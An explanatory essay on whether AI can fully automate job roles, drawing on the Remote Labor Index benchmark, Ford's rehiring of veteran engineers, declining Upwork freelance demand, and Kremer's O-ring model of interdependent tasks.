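# Full Automation of Roles and the Case for Keeping People in Some of Them

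## What does it mean to automate a role, and which claims are in dispute?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. So far, machines have mostly taken over single operations while people kept the jobs those operations were part of. AI systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it conceivable that software could do everything a job holder used to do. Public debate tends to conflate whether this would work with whether people should want it where it does, partly because the word "job" means both a list of tasks and a position that somebody holds.

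### One job in detail

A task is one unit of work with its own output, such as checking a pay slip or computing a repayment schedule. A role is a bundle of tasks that one person holds, along with the authority, relationships and responsibility that go with it. A bank's loan officer, for example, has a role. The United States had about 283,000 loan officer jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile *Loan Officers*. Officers talk with applicants, verify their finances, explain the kinds of loan on offer, and either approve applications or pass them to management. Their central task is underwriting, which means assessing whether an applicant needs the loan and can repay it. Most firms already use underwriting software that produces a recommendation, which the officer reviews alongside the applicant's file before making the final decision. For simple consumer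 loans, the software may do all of the underwriting, but the officer still guides the applicant through the process.

O*NET OnLine's *Loan Officers*, an entry in the US database of occupations, has a longer list of 30 tasks. They run from analysing credit histories to supervising staff and counselling families who spend too much. That is about as full as a written job description gets, and it still omits a good deal, some of which turns up in the same entry's figures on working conditions. Of the people who responded, 84% were in constant contact with others, 49% had "a lot of freedom" to make decisions, 45% met conflict every week though not every day, and 35% called the consequences of an error serious. An officer in a small-town branch probably does most of the following, and it would be surprising to find any of it in her contract:

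- She notices that an applicant's documents are in order and that the story behind them is not, and holds the file back for a day.
- She keeps up with a builder who will want credit again next year.
- When the bank's rule gives a silly result, she takes the case to a manager who has learned to trust her judgement.
- She tells a couple to their faces that they cannot have the house, and puts up with their anger.
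- She shows a new colleague how to do all this.
- Her name is on the loan if it goes bad, so managers and regulators know whom to ask.

These are illustrations, and it is an open question how much they are worth to the bank or its customers. Not everything unwritten is valuable, since some of it is chat and some, like going easy on people one knows, is a fault in a lender.

### From help with a task to a role without people

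An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for a user, deciding the steps itself and using software tools. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a study of automation across US occupations, uses a similar definition but excludes physical robots. A system that receives an application, writes to the applicant for missing bank statements, runs the credit check and files the result is an agent, while a chatbot that drafts a refusal letter on request is hardly one.

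Augmentation means that a person keeps the role and uses AI for part of the work. (Researchers who pool the results of many experiments also use the word to mean that a person with AI does better than a person alone.) Economists usually distinguish augmentation from automation by task rather than by role. In the model that Restrepo (2025) and his co-authors review, technology augments workers when it makes them more productive at tasks they already perform, and it automates tasks when machines or software take them over. Both can happen inside one role. When software takes over the credit assessment for car loans, which a headline might call "automated lending", the bank has automated one task, and the loan officer, who keeps everything else, has an augmented role.

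Full automation of a role is a much stronger condition. It means that an AI system performs the whole role and no person does or checks the work as it happens. At the bank, the system would take applications, ask questions, make decisions, explain refusals, handle the complaints that follow, and contact borrowers who fall behind. Directors might still set the lending policy and read the quarterly losses, but nobody at the bank would look at individual applications.

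Few tasks, let alone roles, seem close to full automation. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) used two language models to rate 18,796 task descriptions on a four-step scale. At the top step, full delegation, an agent completes the task to the standard of a competent worker, and a person only assigns the task and accepts the result. A role made up entirely of such tasks would still fall short of full automation in the strict sense, because a person accepts each result. Weighted by employment in 146 countries, the ratings classed 35.2% of task time as at least partly delegable and 2.5% as fully delegable. These figures deserve some caution because they are models' estimates of what agents could do, and one of the two models, taken alone, put the larger figure at 51.4%. Human ratings of 300 tasks agreed closely with the models' consensus, though one of the paper's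 two authors led the group that produced those ratings.

Human oversight lies between augmentation and full automation. A person reviews the AI system's work and can correct or stop it. An officer who sees every decision but cannot change any of them does not provide oversight, and neither does one who can intervene but signs every file unread. Many organisations lack either the review or the power to intervene. In a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by the accounting and consulting firm EY, *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), 65% reported that they could halt an agent or cut off its access at once, and 52% that they monitored most or all of their agents live.

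By late 2026 agents could do a substantial minority of paid computer work to a professional standard. The best model matched the human freelancer on 41.3% of projects in the Remote Labor Index of 10 November, up from 2.5% for the best model a year earlier, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. AI use is widespread but fairly shallow. US Census figures charted in November in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) show that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees use AI in some business function. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), which reports McKinsey's annual survey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year before. It is less clear how much authority agents have. EY found that 41% of organisations let them make or approve material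 business decisions, but in a November survey of large US companies by the trade publisher PYMNTS, only 20% would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently.

### Three claims about the same bank

Suppose a bank announces that AI agents will replace its loan officers. One customer objects that the agents will lend to the wrong people. Another accepts that the agents may lend as well as the officers but still thinks a person should decide who gets a mortgage. The officers' union objects that its members will lose their livelihoods. All three could sign the same petition, but they would change their minds for different reasons, and the bank would have to do different things to satisfy them.

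The claim that AI alone does the role worse is about results, so the bank could test it by assigning applications at random to officers and to agents, then comparing losses, fraud, breaches of the law and complaints. Equal or better results for the agents would count against the claim. The test is difficult in practice because loans take years to go bad, and the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it cannot count its wrongful refusals. The comparison also has to cover the whole role, including rare and difficult cases, and measure the agents against real officers rather than ideal ones.

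Benchmark scores are poor evidence of whether AI can fill a whole role. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined three benchmarks of professional work for the research group Epoch AI. In all three, the system receives one prompt and delivers one set of outputs, without discussing what the client wants or having to consider company policy or strategy. Brand and Burnham concluded that even high scores would suggest only that people will do these jobs differently, delegating and checking more, and would not establish that AI can do the jobs from end to end. Newer models have beaten the top scores they reported, which date from February 2026, but their argument does not depend on the scores. An agent that handles every sample loan file perfectly has not shown that it can do the rest of the job. Low scores are also inconclusive, because a later agent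 may succeed where this year's failed.

The claim that a person should hold the role even if AI does it as well needs an argument that the role includes something only a person can supply, perhaps a decision-maker who can answer for a refusal. Default rates cannot settle that claim. In August 2026, Bill Gates proposed the label "Human Reserved" for work of this kind, which society leaves to people even where machines could do it. Facts still matter to such arguments. The case for keeping the officer because somebody must answer for the decision is weaker if the bank's directors could fairly answer for it instead, or if officers in practice never answer for anything. Once the agents judge applicants better than the officers do, keeping the officers also means that some families who could have repaid a mortgage will not get one, and a defender of the claim has to say how many such refusals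 are acceptable.

The union claims that the job deserves protection for the worker's sake. The relevant evidence is how much income the officers lose, how long they stay out of work, how losing the occupation affects them apart from the money, and whether compensation or retraining would serve them better than keeping the post. So far there is little evidence of large-scale harm. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The same executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of loan officers will grow by only 1% between 2025 and 2035, held down by technology and bank branch closures. But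 the survey's finding of no effect covers only the years before early 2026, the projection could be wrong, and neither measures the harm to officers whose bank replaces them.

Two thought experiments separate these claims. If the bank paid its officers their full salaries for life to stay at home while the agents did the lending, most of the union's complaint would go away, but the customer who wanted a person to decide would gain nothing. If the bank instead replaced its officers with cheaper ones in another city, that customer would have no complaint, but the union's would remain. In both cases, the customer who worried about bad lending would want to see the figures.

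A dispute over one claim can also distort the evidence for another. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports a survey of 2,400 knowledge workers, including executives, by Workplace Intelligence and the AI company Writer. Of the employees, 29% admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. Sabotage here included using unapproved AI tools, but some workers had tampered with performance reviews or deliberately turned in poor work to make AI look ineffective. If a bank ran its trial with the help of officers who feared for their jobs, the results could reflect that fear rather than the AI's ability.

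### Performance objections and principle objections

An objection to AI in a role is a performance objection if it rests on AI doing the role worse, so it no longer applies if AI improves enough. A principle objection applies however well AI performs. One can usually tell which kind an objection is by asking the objector whether they would still object to an AI system that made fewer mistakes than any officer in the bank. The union's objection would also remain, and would even grow as AI improved, but it is better treated separately from the view that a person must decide, because a good enough settlement for the workers could answer the union's objection but not that view.

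The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarizes a working paper by Simon Friis and James Riley, who surveyed 2,357 American adults about automating occupations. Respondents rated samples from a set of 940 occupations twice, first considering AI as it was and then imagining AI that outperforms people at lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%, but opposition to automating clergy, childcare workers and therapists did not change. Principle probably explains only part of the remaining 42%, since Friis and Riley describe the group of occupations that stays off limits as small. Some respondents may not have believed AI could become that capable, and others may have been thinking of the people who would lose the work.

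*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which reports two studies of four applications of AI, suggests that some resistance is firmer. Most participants did not oppose the use of AI, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it even if it proved beneficial. People are not always good at predicting what would change their minds, and it is easy to sound resolute in a survey. Such results show how common principle objections are, but deciding whether any of them is correct requires argument.

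### Two things people mean by "experience"

The common objection that AI lacks experience can fall on either side of this line, depending on what "experience" means. People may mean that AI has not learned by doing the job. O*NET OnLine places loan officers among the occupations that usually require several years of related work or training, and a bank has obvious reasons to prefer an officer who has seen a few hundred loans go wrong. In this sense the complaint is a performance objection, because it would no longer apply if an agent without that experience made equally good decisions across the whole role.

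Or they may mean that AI feels nothing, which philosophers would describe as lacking phenomenal consciousness. There is something it is like to be in pain, or to be ashamed of a debt, and the objector believes that there is nothing it is like to be a loan-processing agent. The two senses are independent. A graduate on her first morning at the bank feels a great deal but has no experience of lending, while a system trained on thirty years of loan records might have absorbed much of what practice teaches and feel nothing.

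An agent's lack of feeling is not by itself a reason to keep it out of the role, since people don't object to calculators on that ground. The objector needs a further premise. One candidate is that a loan officer who has never felt worry or shame will misjudge people who do, which is again an objection about performance and can be tested. Another is that a bank owes its applicants a decision by someone capable of caring what happens to them. Even a perfect lending record would not answer that objection.

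## What has happened when AI was given a whole job?

Usable evidence on whether AI alone does a job worse than a person began to appear in late 2025. The most careful results come from a test in which AI agents attempt commissioned work that professionals have already done. Ford's experience shows what can go wrong when a large firm relies on AI and neglects its experienced staff. In the freelance market, clients who stopped hiring freelancers have mostly not returned to them. No AI system in these cases held a complete role without anyone checking its work, so the evidence about full automation is indirect.

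### Commissioned work as a test

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to measure how much paid computer work an agent can complete from start to finish. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes its 240 projects, most of which came from experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire people by the project. The professionals reported spending over 6,000 hours on them, at a total price of over $140,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours, and the average price was $633. One project is to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another is to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments.

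Each project includes a brief, the files needed for the work, and the professional's finished work. The agent receives the brief and the files and has to return finished work of its own. Three evaluators then compare the two versions and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's version is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

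The evaluators' 94.4% agreement rate is limited evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost all of the early work failed. Two judges who each passed 3% of it at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The comparison also set a high standard for the agents. The freelancers had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork and offered samples of their own past work, and the researchers cut 550 initial projects down to 240, partly on quality. A client who hires someone on Upwork has no guarantee of similar quality and will sometimes get late or poor work.

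Even so, the first results, from October 2025, were clearly poor. The best agent, a commercial product called Manus, matched the professional on 2.5% of projects, or six of 240. At the freelancers' prices, those six were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%, so Manus succeeded mainly on cheaper projects. Across the agents tested, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and collecting data from the web.

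### From 2.5% to 16% and beyond

Scores then rose quickly. The rates below come from the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the project counts are calculated from those rates. Anthropic makes the Opus and Fable models, and OpenAI makes GPT-5.5.

| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
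| Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Fable 5, mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

The early gains in this table are too small to mean much, since four more projects could be luck. Fable 5's lead is more substantial. Treating the projects as a random sample of such work gives Fable 5's score a margin of error of about five percentage points.

Some publications, including the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, give Fable 5's score as 16.1% instead of the leaderboard's 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% corresponds to 35 successes out of 218. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its score would have fallen to 14.6%. The government later lifted the restrictions. The leaderboard's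 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes out of 240, so the evaluators probably finished the set and Fable 5 passed three of the remaining 22.

The best score had reached 41.3% by 10 November, according to the Dutch news report mentioned earlier. That figure is second-hand and so a little less reliable than the others, but 2.5% is badly out of date as the best score.

Scores rose partly because agents got more time, money and software. At launch each agent had a budget of $30 per project, and Brand and Burnham report that it also had only an hour and little of the software it needed. When the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* announced the mid-2026 scores, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised each draft, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. These changes can't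 explain the whole rise, though. Opus 4.5 already had more time and better software when it scored 3.75%, and Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same tools, although its budget was three times as large ($150 against $50).

A firm would in any case buy the whole system, critic included, so it would care more about the cost. Suppose a client tries an agent on every project and pays a freelancer whenever the agent fails. With a success rate of 15.8% and an average fee of $633, trying the agent first saves about $100 in fees per project. It is worth doing only if the agent's run and the checking together cost less than that. At 41.3% the saving would be about $260. (Both sums assume that agents succeed equally often on cheap and expensive projects, which was not true of Manus.)

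The Center found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed for a project increased. The models still couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A manager therefore can't tell which parts of a job are safe to hand over from how long they take a person.

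### Who notices the bad work?

An automation rate of 16% means that about five in six deliverables are not good enough, and someone has to identify them. In a fully automated role, no person can do this as the work happens, so the system would have to detect its own failures. The Center for AI Safety tested something close to this when it built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators. The judge opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the agent's version. The Center calibrated the judge so that its verdicts on older models matched the human pass rate.

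The judge was far too lenient on newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, when people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, when people passed 8.33%. Even if it passed every piece of Opus 4.8's work that the human evaluators accepted, more than half of what it passed was work they had rejected. It still ranked the models almost correctly, so a developer could use it to compare two models, but a client could not use it to decide whether to pay for a piece of work.

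A bathroom renovation shows how such errors arise. The brief asked for floor plans and photorealistic pictures of the new design, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, alongside a crude and malformed model. To catch this, a judge has to open the model and inspect its geometry, but operating professional software is among the things agents do worst, so the same weakness harms both the work and the checking. A judge that could use the software properly would remove this particular problem, and nothing suggests that it is permanent.

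### What the brief has already settled

Brand and Burnham's objection to self-contained tasks would apply to the Remote Labor Index even if AI scored much higher on it. The professional who did each project also supplied its brief and files, and the researchers checked that these contained everything needed to complete it. In ordinary work, finding out what the client wants can be a large part of the job. The client may not know, or may say one thing and mean another, and the worker often finds out only when the client dislikes the first draft.

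The benchmark also excludes projects that involve dealing with the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that depend on a team, such as project management. It leaves out physical work and work whose value takes time to appear, such as improving a site's position in search results. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an agent could score 100% and still do worse than people at the excluded work. But the benchmark doesn't test how well AI would do at that work, and an agent might be better at tutoring than at animation.

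A comparison by Brand and Burnham in February 2026 shows how much a score depends on the choice of tasks. The best systems then scored about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. They scored 30% on APEX-Agents, which has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 74% on GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations. All three are meant to measure valuable professional work. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, which suits language models, whereas the Remote Labor Index has many tasks in video, sound and 3D design. Quoting any one of these scores as the share of jobs that AI can do would be a mistake.

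Brand and Burnham think self-contained projects are fairly realistic for freelancing, where the worker usually knows little about the client's business. Such projects are much less realistic for an employee, whose work may depend on last year's files or on what a colleague said in the corridor. So the Remote Labor Index is decent evidence about one-off commissions but weak evidence about jobs inside an organisation. Evidence about those jobs has to come from what happened to employers.

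### Ford and its veteran engineers

Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, told reporters that the company had been relying more and more on automated systems for quality control and was not getting the results it wanted, TTNews reported. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had "mistakenly" believed that it could introduce AI, feed in its design requirements and get a high-quality product. He added that the company had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers.

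Jacobs's explanation, in *Ford learned the hard way that AI can't replace experienced engineers*, is that experienced people had left the company and much of what they knew was missing from the AI systems' training data, often because nobody had written it down. The systems then missed problems that a veteran of several product cycles would have anticipated.

Press accounts conflict on how the engineers came back. The most popular version, that Ford dismissed some 350 engineers, replaced them with AI and then had to rehire them, is the least well supported. FOX 2 Detroit's *Ford AI challenges* refers to layoffs in its headline, but none of the Ford statements it quotes mentions any. In a news release of June 2026, Ford stated that it had hired roughly 300 veteran engineers. In a later statement, quoted by Rosenholtz in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, the company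 said it had added more than 350 experienced specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", so some of them had evidently never left. According to Fortune (2026), Ford did the hiring over three years and took on both former employees and people from suppliers. Galhotra said that Ford "brought back" technical specialists, which fits the former employees but doesn't explain why they had left.

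The experienced engineers now have no daily production schedules to meet. They run compulsory weekly design reviews to look for possible failures before a design reaches the factory, when mistakes are cheapest to correct. They also teach younger colleagues and help decide what data goes into the AI systems. Ford still uses AI for much of the repetitive inspection. It has 900 AI-powered cameras looking for defects, and it has added more than 100,000 AI-driven tests that engineers can rerun whenever a vehicle's software changes. A 40-person team works on catching software faults early.

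The new arrangement seems to be working, though it is hard to say how much the engineers contributed. JD Power (2026), a US survey of owners about problems with their new cars, ranked Ford highest among mass-market brands for initial quality. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, says the engineers are helping to save hundreds of millions of dollars. But new cars improved across the industry that year, in nine of the study's ten categories. Ford also reports that it replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its engineering, supply and manufacturing operations over the same few years, and it had put those operations under one leader in 2023. Any of these changes could have improved quality. Ford was also telling the story when it was doing well, only a year after it set a record for recalls.

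Ford's case therefore supports the fairly modest performance objection that AI trained on incomplete records, in a company that had neglected its experts, did not deliver the quality managers expected. To test a stronger claim, Ford would have needed to have AI systems review some designs and veteran engineers review others, which it never did. The objection could also weaken over time, because part of the engineers' work is to put what they know into the systems. Rosenholtz suspects the engineers are training their own replacements. Ford has not announced a plan to replace them, although Farley has predicted that AI will replace half of all white-collar workers.

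### Why nobody knows how often firms reverse course

A single company cannot show how common such changes of mind are. Some employer surveys, particularly those by staffing firms, cover whether managers have refilled posts they cut because of AI, but they measure the share of managers who have done so, not the share of roles. If 100 firms each gave ten roles to AI and 30 of them later gave one role back to a person, a survey would show that 30% of firms had reversed course, even though AI would still be doing 970 of the 1,000 roles.

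The choice of respondents adds to the problem, because a staffing firm tends to survey people who hire. A department that successfully replaced its staff has less hiring to do, so it is less likely to be in the sample. Respondents also have to judge for themselves whether AI caused a cut, when it may have been a convenient explanation for one their employer would have made anyway. And a company that earns its fees by placing workers has an obvious interest in finding that employers need workers after all. The answers can still show that reversals happen and what reasons managers give for them.

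There may also be fewer cases to count than the headlines suggest. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect of AI on employment at their firms, and firms that haven't replaced anyone have no replacements to reverse. To estimate how often firms reverse these replacements, a researcher would have to start with a list of roles that firms had actually handed to AI, drawn up before anyone knew the outcome, and check a year or two later who was doing the work. Without such a list, failures that executives discuss in public will get more attention than replacements that nobody had reason to mention.

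### Freelancers whose clients stopped ordering

AI has gone furthest in replacing people where nobody has to announce it, as when a client who no longer needs a freelancer doesn't post the next project. Upwork's managers acknowledged on an earnings call in early 2026 that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The article also cites an analysis by the data firm Vollna of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025, which found that postings had fallen in 11 of 12 main categories. Postings fell by 32% for writing, 27% for IT and networking, and 20% for translation.

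Beginners have lost the most work. Entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Their share of the market had already dropped from nearly 15% in 2024 to under 9% in 2025.

AI is probably not responsible for all of this, since a market can shrink for many reasons and these figures only count postings. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), a blog post about research at the University of California, Los Angeles, gives a smaller estimate. Two researchers there followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%. This is much smaller than the one-third fall in writing projects, but the two figures measure different things over different periods,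 and both show a decline.

These losses are puzzling given the results of the Remote Labor Index. Its median project cost $200, well inside the price range where Upwork saw demand weaken, yet in mid-2026 the best agent still failed at about five in six of the benchmark's projects. Part of the explanation is that writing and translation, which suit language models far better than animation does, have little weight in the benchmark. Clients may also accept work below a professional standard. Somebody who needs a poster for a school fair might well prefer a passable one for free to a good one for $80, but the evaluators would mark the passable one as a failure.

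These clients have not handed a whole job to AI. Huxiu describes clients who once paid for a translation or a few product descriptions and now produce them with ChatGPT. The client decides what is needed, reads the result and puts up with its flaws. The freelancer's paid role has disappeared without being fully automated in the strict sense, because the client does the work that AI does not. The freelancer still loses the income, which matters to anyone who thinks that jobs deserve protection for the worker's sake.

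The missing orders also don't show that AI does the work as well as professionals did. A client who stops ordering has found AI good enough at its price, and nobody has compared the new product descriptions with the old ones. But the same evidence counts against the broad objection that AI performs too poorly to work without a professional. If it had badly disappointed most of these clients, many would probably have returned, yet the figures for early 2026 show demand still falling.

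Clients who still hire have become less particular about whom they hire. SmarterArticles reports that in the exposed categories, the information freelancers give about themselves, such as education, job history and client ratings, became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who gets work, while the posted hourly rate became more useful. Experience seems to be valued less in this market than it used to be, perhaps because clients now assume that anyone with an AI tool can do a decent job. Ford reached the opposite conclusion about the value of its engineers' experience.

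Other freelancers have gained. Huxiu reports that the number of generative AI contracts on Upwork rose by 90% in the year to early 2026, although average income per contract fell by 13%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study conducted with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both findings can be true, because AI contracts can pay less than they used to and still pay more than the average contract. But both companies profit when people believe that AI creates work. Huxiu gives the example of a senior marketing consultant who used AI to serve twice as many clients and charged 20% more per hour. The clients were paying for someone to take responsibility for a complicated result, and the consultant left much of the execution to AI.

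## Why can AI do most of a job's tasks and still not do the job?

The number of workers who can keep their roles, as the marketing consultant did, depends on how closely the tasks in their jobs are connected. If one badly done task spoils the rest, an AI system that does eight out of ten tasks very well can still produce work that nobody wants. This objection to full automation is about performance, and it is fragile because it hardly applies to jobs whose tasks are easy to separate.

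### The task model and so-so automation

Economists usually analyse automation with the task model, which Acemoglu and Restrepo set out in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In this model, a firm has to complete a range of tasks to produce anything, and it gives each task to people or to capital (which includes software), whichever is cheaper. When a machine takes over a task, people lose that work, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. Two other effects can make up for this loss. Cheaper production may increase sales, which increases the demand for people in the tasks they still do. Technology also creates new tasks in which people have the advantage, which is the reinstatement effect. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives app developers and drone pilots as examples.

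Reinstatement used to keep up with displacement in the United States. *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* (Dizikes, 2020) reports Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for industries that adopted automation. Displacement averaged 17% of jobs and reinstatement 19% between 1947 and 1987, compared with 16% and 10% between 1987 and 2016.

The model also implies that mediocre machines can be worse for workers than excellent ones. Suppose that answering a customer's call costs a firm $5 with a person and $4.80 with a machine. The person loses the work whether the machine saves 20 cents or $4.50. But a firm that saves $4.50 a call can cut its prices, win customers and hire people for whatever the machine can't do, while a saving of 20 cents pays for almost none of that. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that save so little "so-so technologies". Acemoglu's examples, in Dizikes's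 article, are automated phone menus and supermarket self-checkout, where the customer does the cashier's work unpaid. The shop saves wages and doesn't pay for the customer's time, so it can profit from a machine that does the job worse.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that the model usually treats tasks as technologically independent, which is a problem when it is applied to a whole role. Many forecasts inherit this assumption. They measure a job's "exposure", roughly the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, and readers take 80% exposure to mean that 80% of the job will go. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Imas objects that following most of the steps in a recipe does not produce most of a dinner.

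### Kremer's O-ring production function

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather at the launch made one kind, the rubber seals known as O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the accident as the emblem of any process in which a single mistake can destroy most of the product's value. For a process with n tasks, expected output is proportional to

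q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is the quality of one task, meaning the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, once somebody has done that task. (Kremer's full formula also includes capital and a scale factor.) A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who always leaves a small flaw that costs 5% of the value. It can equally describe one who is perfect 19 times out of 20 and ruins the product the other time.

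Because the qualities multiply, a firm can't make up for poor work with more of it. Two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one, for example. A good worker is also more valuable among other good workers, because a mistake there destroys more value. Kremer used this to explain why skilled people cluster in the same firms, and why modest differences in skill between countries could go with enormous differences in income. He was writing about people, but the same arithmetic applies if a machine does some of the tasks.

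### A job with ten tasks

In a job with ten tasks, all of which have to go right, a person might do each at a quality of 0.98. An AI system might do eight of them slightly better, at 0.99, and the other two much worse, at 0.70. These numbers are invented, but the pattern of strengths and weaknesses is familiar.

| Who does the work | Calculation | Quality of the result |
|---|---|---|
| The person does all ten tasks | 0.98¹⁰ | 0.82 |
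| AI does all ten | 0.99⁸ × 0.70² | 0.45 |
| AI does eight, the person does two | 0.99⁸ × 0.98² | 0.89 |
| The same, and the person improves by concentrating on two | 0.99⁸ × 0.995² | 0.91 |

The AI system's finished work is worth little more than half of the person's, even though its plain average across the ten tasks is 0.93 against her 0.98 and it beats her on eight of them. Making it perfect at those eight tasks would only raise its result from 0.45 to 0.49, so a developer could keep improving those scores and a customer would barely notice. To match the person working alone, the system has to improve from 0.70 to about 0.94 on the two tasks it does badly.

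The person's work also becomes more valuable as the AI becomes more reliable. If she improves from 0.98 to 0.995 on each of her two tasks, the result gains 2.7 percentage points when AI does the other eight at 0.99, but only 1.3 points when it does them at 0.90. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the labour economist David Autor, who made the general point in 2015 that when automation makes some steps of a process cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

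### What happens to the time AI saves

The last row of the table relies on an idea from Gans and Goldfarb. Their paper, *O-Ring Automation*, applies Kremer's multiplication to the tasks within one person's job. The worker divides a fixed number of hours among her tasks, and does each one better the longer she spends on it. Once machines take over some tasks, she has more time for each of the others. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

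In the simplest version, which Imas works through, quality is proportional to time. Somebody who goes from n tasks to n − k then does each remaining one n/(n − k) times as well. It follows that total output rises if the machine's quality, as a fraction of the worker's old quality, is greater than

((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

With ten tasks and eight automated, this comes to 0.67, so the machine could be a third worse than the person at every task it took over and the product would still improve.

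That is too generous for many jobs, because someone who already gets a task right 98% of the time can't do it five times as well. In the ten-task example, even if concentrating on two tasks lets the person do them perfectly, the result is worse than the person's own 0.82 once AI's quality on each of the other eight falls below about 0.976. Focusing on fewer tasks probably helps a lot when people are badly rushed, such as a doctor with ten minutes per patient, and only a little when they already have time to do the work properly.

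Employers can also use the saved time to have each worker serve more customers. If the two remaining tasks take a fifth of the time that all ten did, one person could serve five times as many customers, and the firm would need only one person where it used to need five, unless lower prices brought in far more customers. Imas gives the example of a calculator factory whose ten workers become ten times as productive. If people want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs. The workers who keep the remaining tasks become more productive and are typically better paid, but there may be very few of them.

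The time AI frees may not go to the difficult work, either. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to redesign 10,000 roles in the UK Civil Service around AI. The model's designs cut administration from 30.0% of working time to 24.6% and raised checking and assurance from 8.7% to 14.5%. It mostly gave people AI output to review, along with routine reporting and monitoring. Managers might choose differently, but these redesigns suggest that freeing people's time does not ensure they will spend it on the tasks where they are most useful.

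### Integration tasks

The tasks that take longest to automate with AI are often integration tasks, which connect the other tasks in a job. They consist of deciding what is wanted, handling cases that don't fit, and joining separate pieces of work into one result. Job descriptions tend to leave them out. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that he knew of no identified task at which radiologists beat AI, yet the profession was growing. He suspected that the view of jobs as bundles of tasks was incomplete. He thought people readily accept that view of other people's jobs but would reject it for their own.

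Deciding what is needed comes early in a job, so a mistake there wastes the work that follows. If a couple asks a bank for a larger mortgage when they need a longer one, even a flawless assessment of the larger loan does not help them.

Exceptions matter because they can take up much of the working time. *The Last Human Gate (2026)*, a paper on automating review work inside organisations, warns that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases cost more than average. If 90 out of 100 loan files take an hour each and the other ten take nine hours each, an agent that handles all the routine files automates 90% of the cases but only half of the work. Somebody also has to spot the exceptions. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* describes a Chinese customer service firm that had used its own AI model for two years and still needed human agents to pick up what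 customers were not saying outright. A manager there thought passing each conversation back and forth between AI and people would cost too much.

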